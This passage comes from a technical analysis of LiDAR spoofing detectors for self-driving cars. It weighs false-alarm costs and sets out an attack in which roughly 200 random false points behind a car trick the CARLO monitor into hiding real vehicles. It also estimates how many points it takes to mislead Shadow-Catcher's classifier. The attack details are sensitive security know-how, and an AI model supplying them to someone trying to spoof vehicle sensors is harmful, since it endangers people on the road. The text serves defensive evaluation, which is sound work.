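How the car responds to an alarm matters as much as the monitor's detection and false alarm rates, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 hours and leads to a crash 27.3% of the time, and that a monitor detects 90% of these errors early enough to prevent the crash. Suppose also that one in 10,000 needless emergency stops causes a crash, which is an invented figure. The monitor then prevents about 0.25 crashes per 1,000 hours, but it causes just as many if it triggers 2.5 needless stops an hour. At 360 an hour, it would cause about 36 crashes per 1,000 hours. If an alarm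 only slowed the car slightly, the monitor could raise many more false alarms before they outweighed the benefit.

A useful test would run the whole vehicle with and without the monitor, in normal traffic and during attacks. It would report collisions, needless stops per hour and the time from the start of an error to a safe response. None of the rates in the comparison table measures any of these.

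### False alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker may want a monitor to raise false alarms, as in the attack that used CARLO to hide real cars. Hallyburton and colleagues placed 200 false points behind each car in no particular pattern. The attack worked better on more distant cars, probably because they return fewer points of their own.

This attack is easier than creating a fake car because the points do not have to resemble any object. A test that counts only undetected fakes would miss it, so CARLO's detection rate could stay at 95% even if attackers could use the monitor to hide real cars.

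Hau and colleagues anticipated the problem, since one false point in the right place is enough to make Shadow-Catcher's score abnormal. They calculated how many false points an attacker would need to mislead its second classifier, which uses point density to tell a fake object from a tampered shadow. Up to 200 were not enough when the shadow started with no groups of points, as 86.2% of the real shadows did. An attacker might need fewer if the shadow already contains groups of points. The result also assumes that the 200-point limit on spoofing holds and that the object's box is correct.

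When the classifier recognises tampering, the vehicle still needs a suitable response. If it slows down and keeps the object in its list, the attacker can cause needless braking but cannot use the monitor to hide a car.
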